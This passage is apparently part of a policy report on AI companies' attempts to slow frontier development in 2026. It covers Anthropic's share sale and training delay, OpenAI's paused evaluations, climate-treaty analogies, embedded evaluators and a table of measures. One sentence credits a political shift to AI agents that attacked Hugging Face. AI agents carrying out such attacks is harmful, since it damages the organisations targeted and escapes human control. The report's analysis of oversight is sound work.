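Companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares rose by 5% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. The rise is weak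 evidence of what they think about safety, because Amodei's essay also described how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software, and shares in several software companies fell that day. A year's delay, while rivals kept releasing better models, would test investors' patience much more.

### Conditional offers and warnings from companies

A company that says it will slow down if others do may be looking for an excuse to continue. The EU made a similar offer before the Copenhagen climate summit, when it said it would cut emissions further if others did. This was not free riding, because the EU made its smaller cut regardless. A conditional offer is a first step towards agreement if the party making it acts at once and others can check whether it has kept its word.

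By this standard, the offers between American companies are a real but small first step. Anthropic's delay was unconditional. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost", and complained that it could not tell whether rivals were following comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could check whether they were. The offer to China is much weaker, because it combines a request for China's cooperation with an effort to keep China behind.

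Slowing down alone is also harder for an AI company than cutting emissions alone is for a country in Barrett's treaty game. The country pays for its cuts, but the company may also lose customers to competitors that don't slow down.

The companies also differ in what they have said about their own products. Exxon encouraged doubt about global warming, which helped politicians who wanted to do nothing, whereas AI companies have made the danger harder to deny. Only 17 days after Amodei's first essay, a president who had dismissed a slowdown signed a safety accord with the companies. But the accord left out the slowdown, and Wright credits the change in politics mostly to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That attack was more convincing than a warning from someone who is selling shares, because anyone can investigate it.

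The companies' warnings have also made some people more suspicious. Some readers saw Amodei's first essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, and Chinese commentators saw it as a plan to protect an American lead. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss this way because he had given up his job.

### What had taken effect by early December

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Working at Anthropic; OpenAI has made the same commitment |
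| Anthropic's delay | In effect until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Planned as a trial |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| Hotline between the United States and China | Announced |
| Amodei's five principles and the ban on superintelligence | Proposals for laws that Congress has not passed |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | A proposal to other companies |

Even the first of these falls short of what the companies promised. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

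The answer to the first of the four questions is yes, because many of the people building AI foresee serious harm from it. The answer to the second is yes only for individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each made decisions about their own models, but no government has restricted the pace of frontier AI, and the one document a president signed does not mention it.

The attempts of 2026 have changed the outcome by a few weeks at most. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the companies' decisions, Anthropic would probably have started training its next model before the end of the year. The delay is real, but a rival could easily offset it.

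The fourth question has no answer yet. If Anthropic's security is still inadequate in January, it will have to choose, this time under shareholder scrutiny, between postponing the training again and breaking a public promise.
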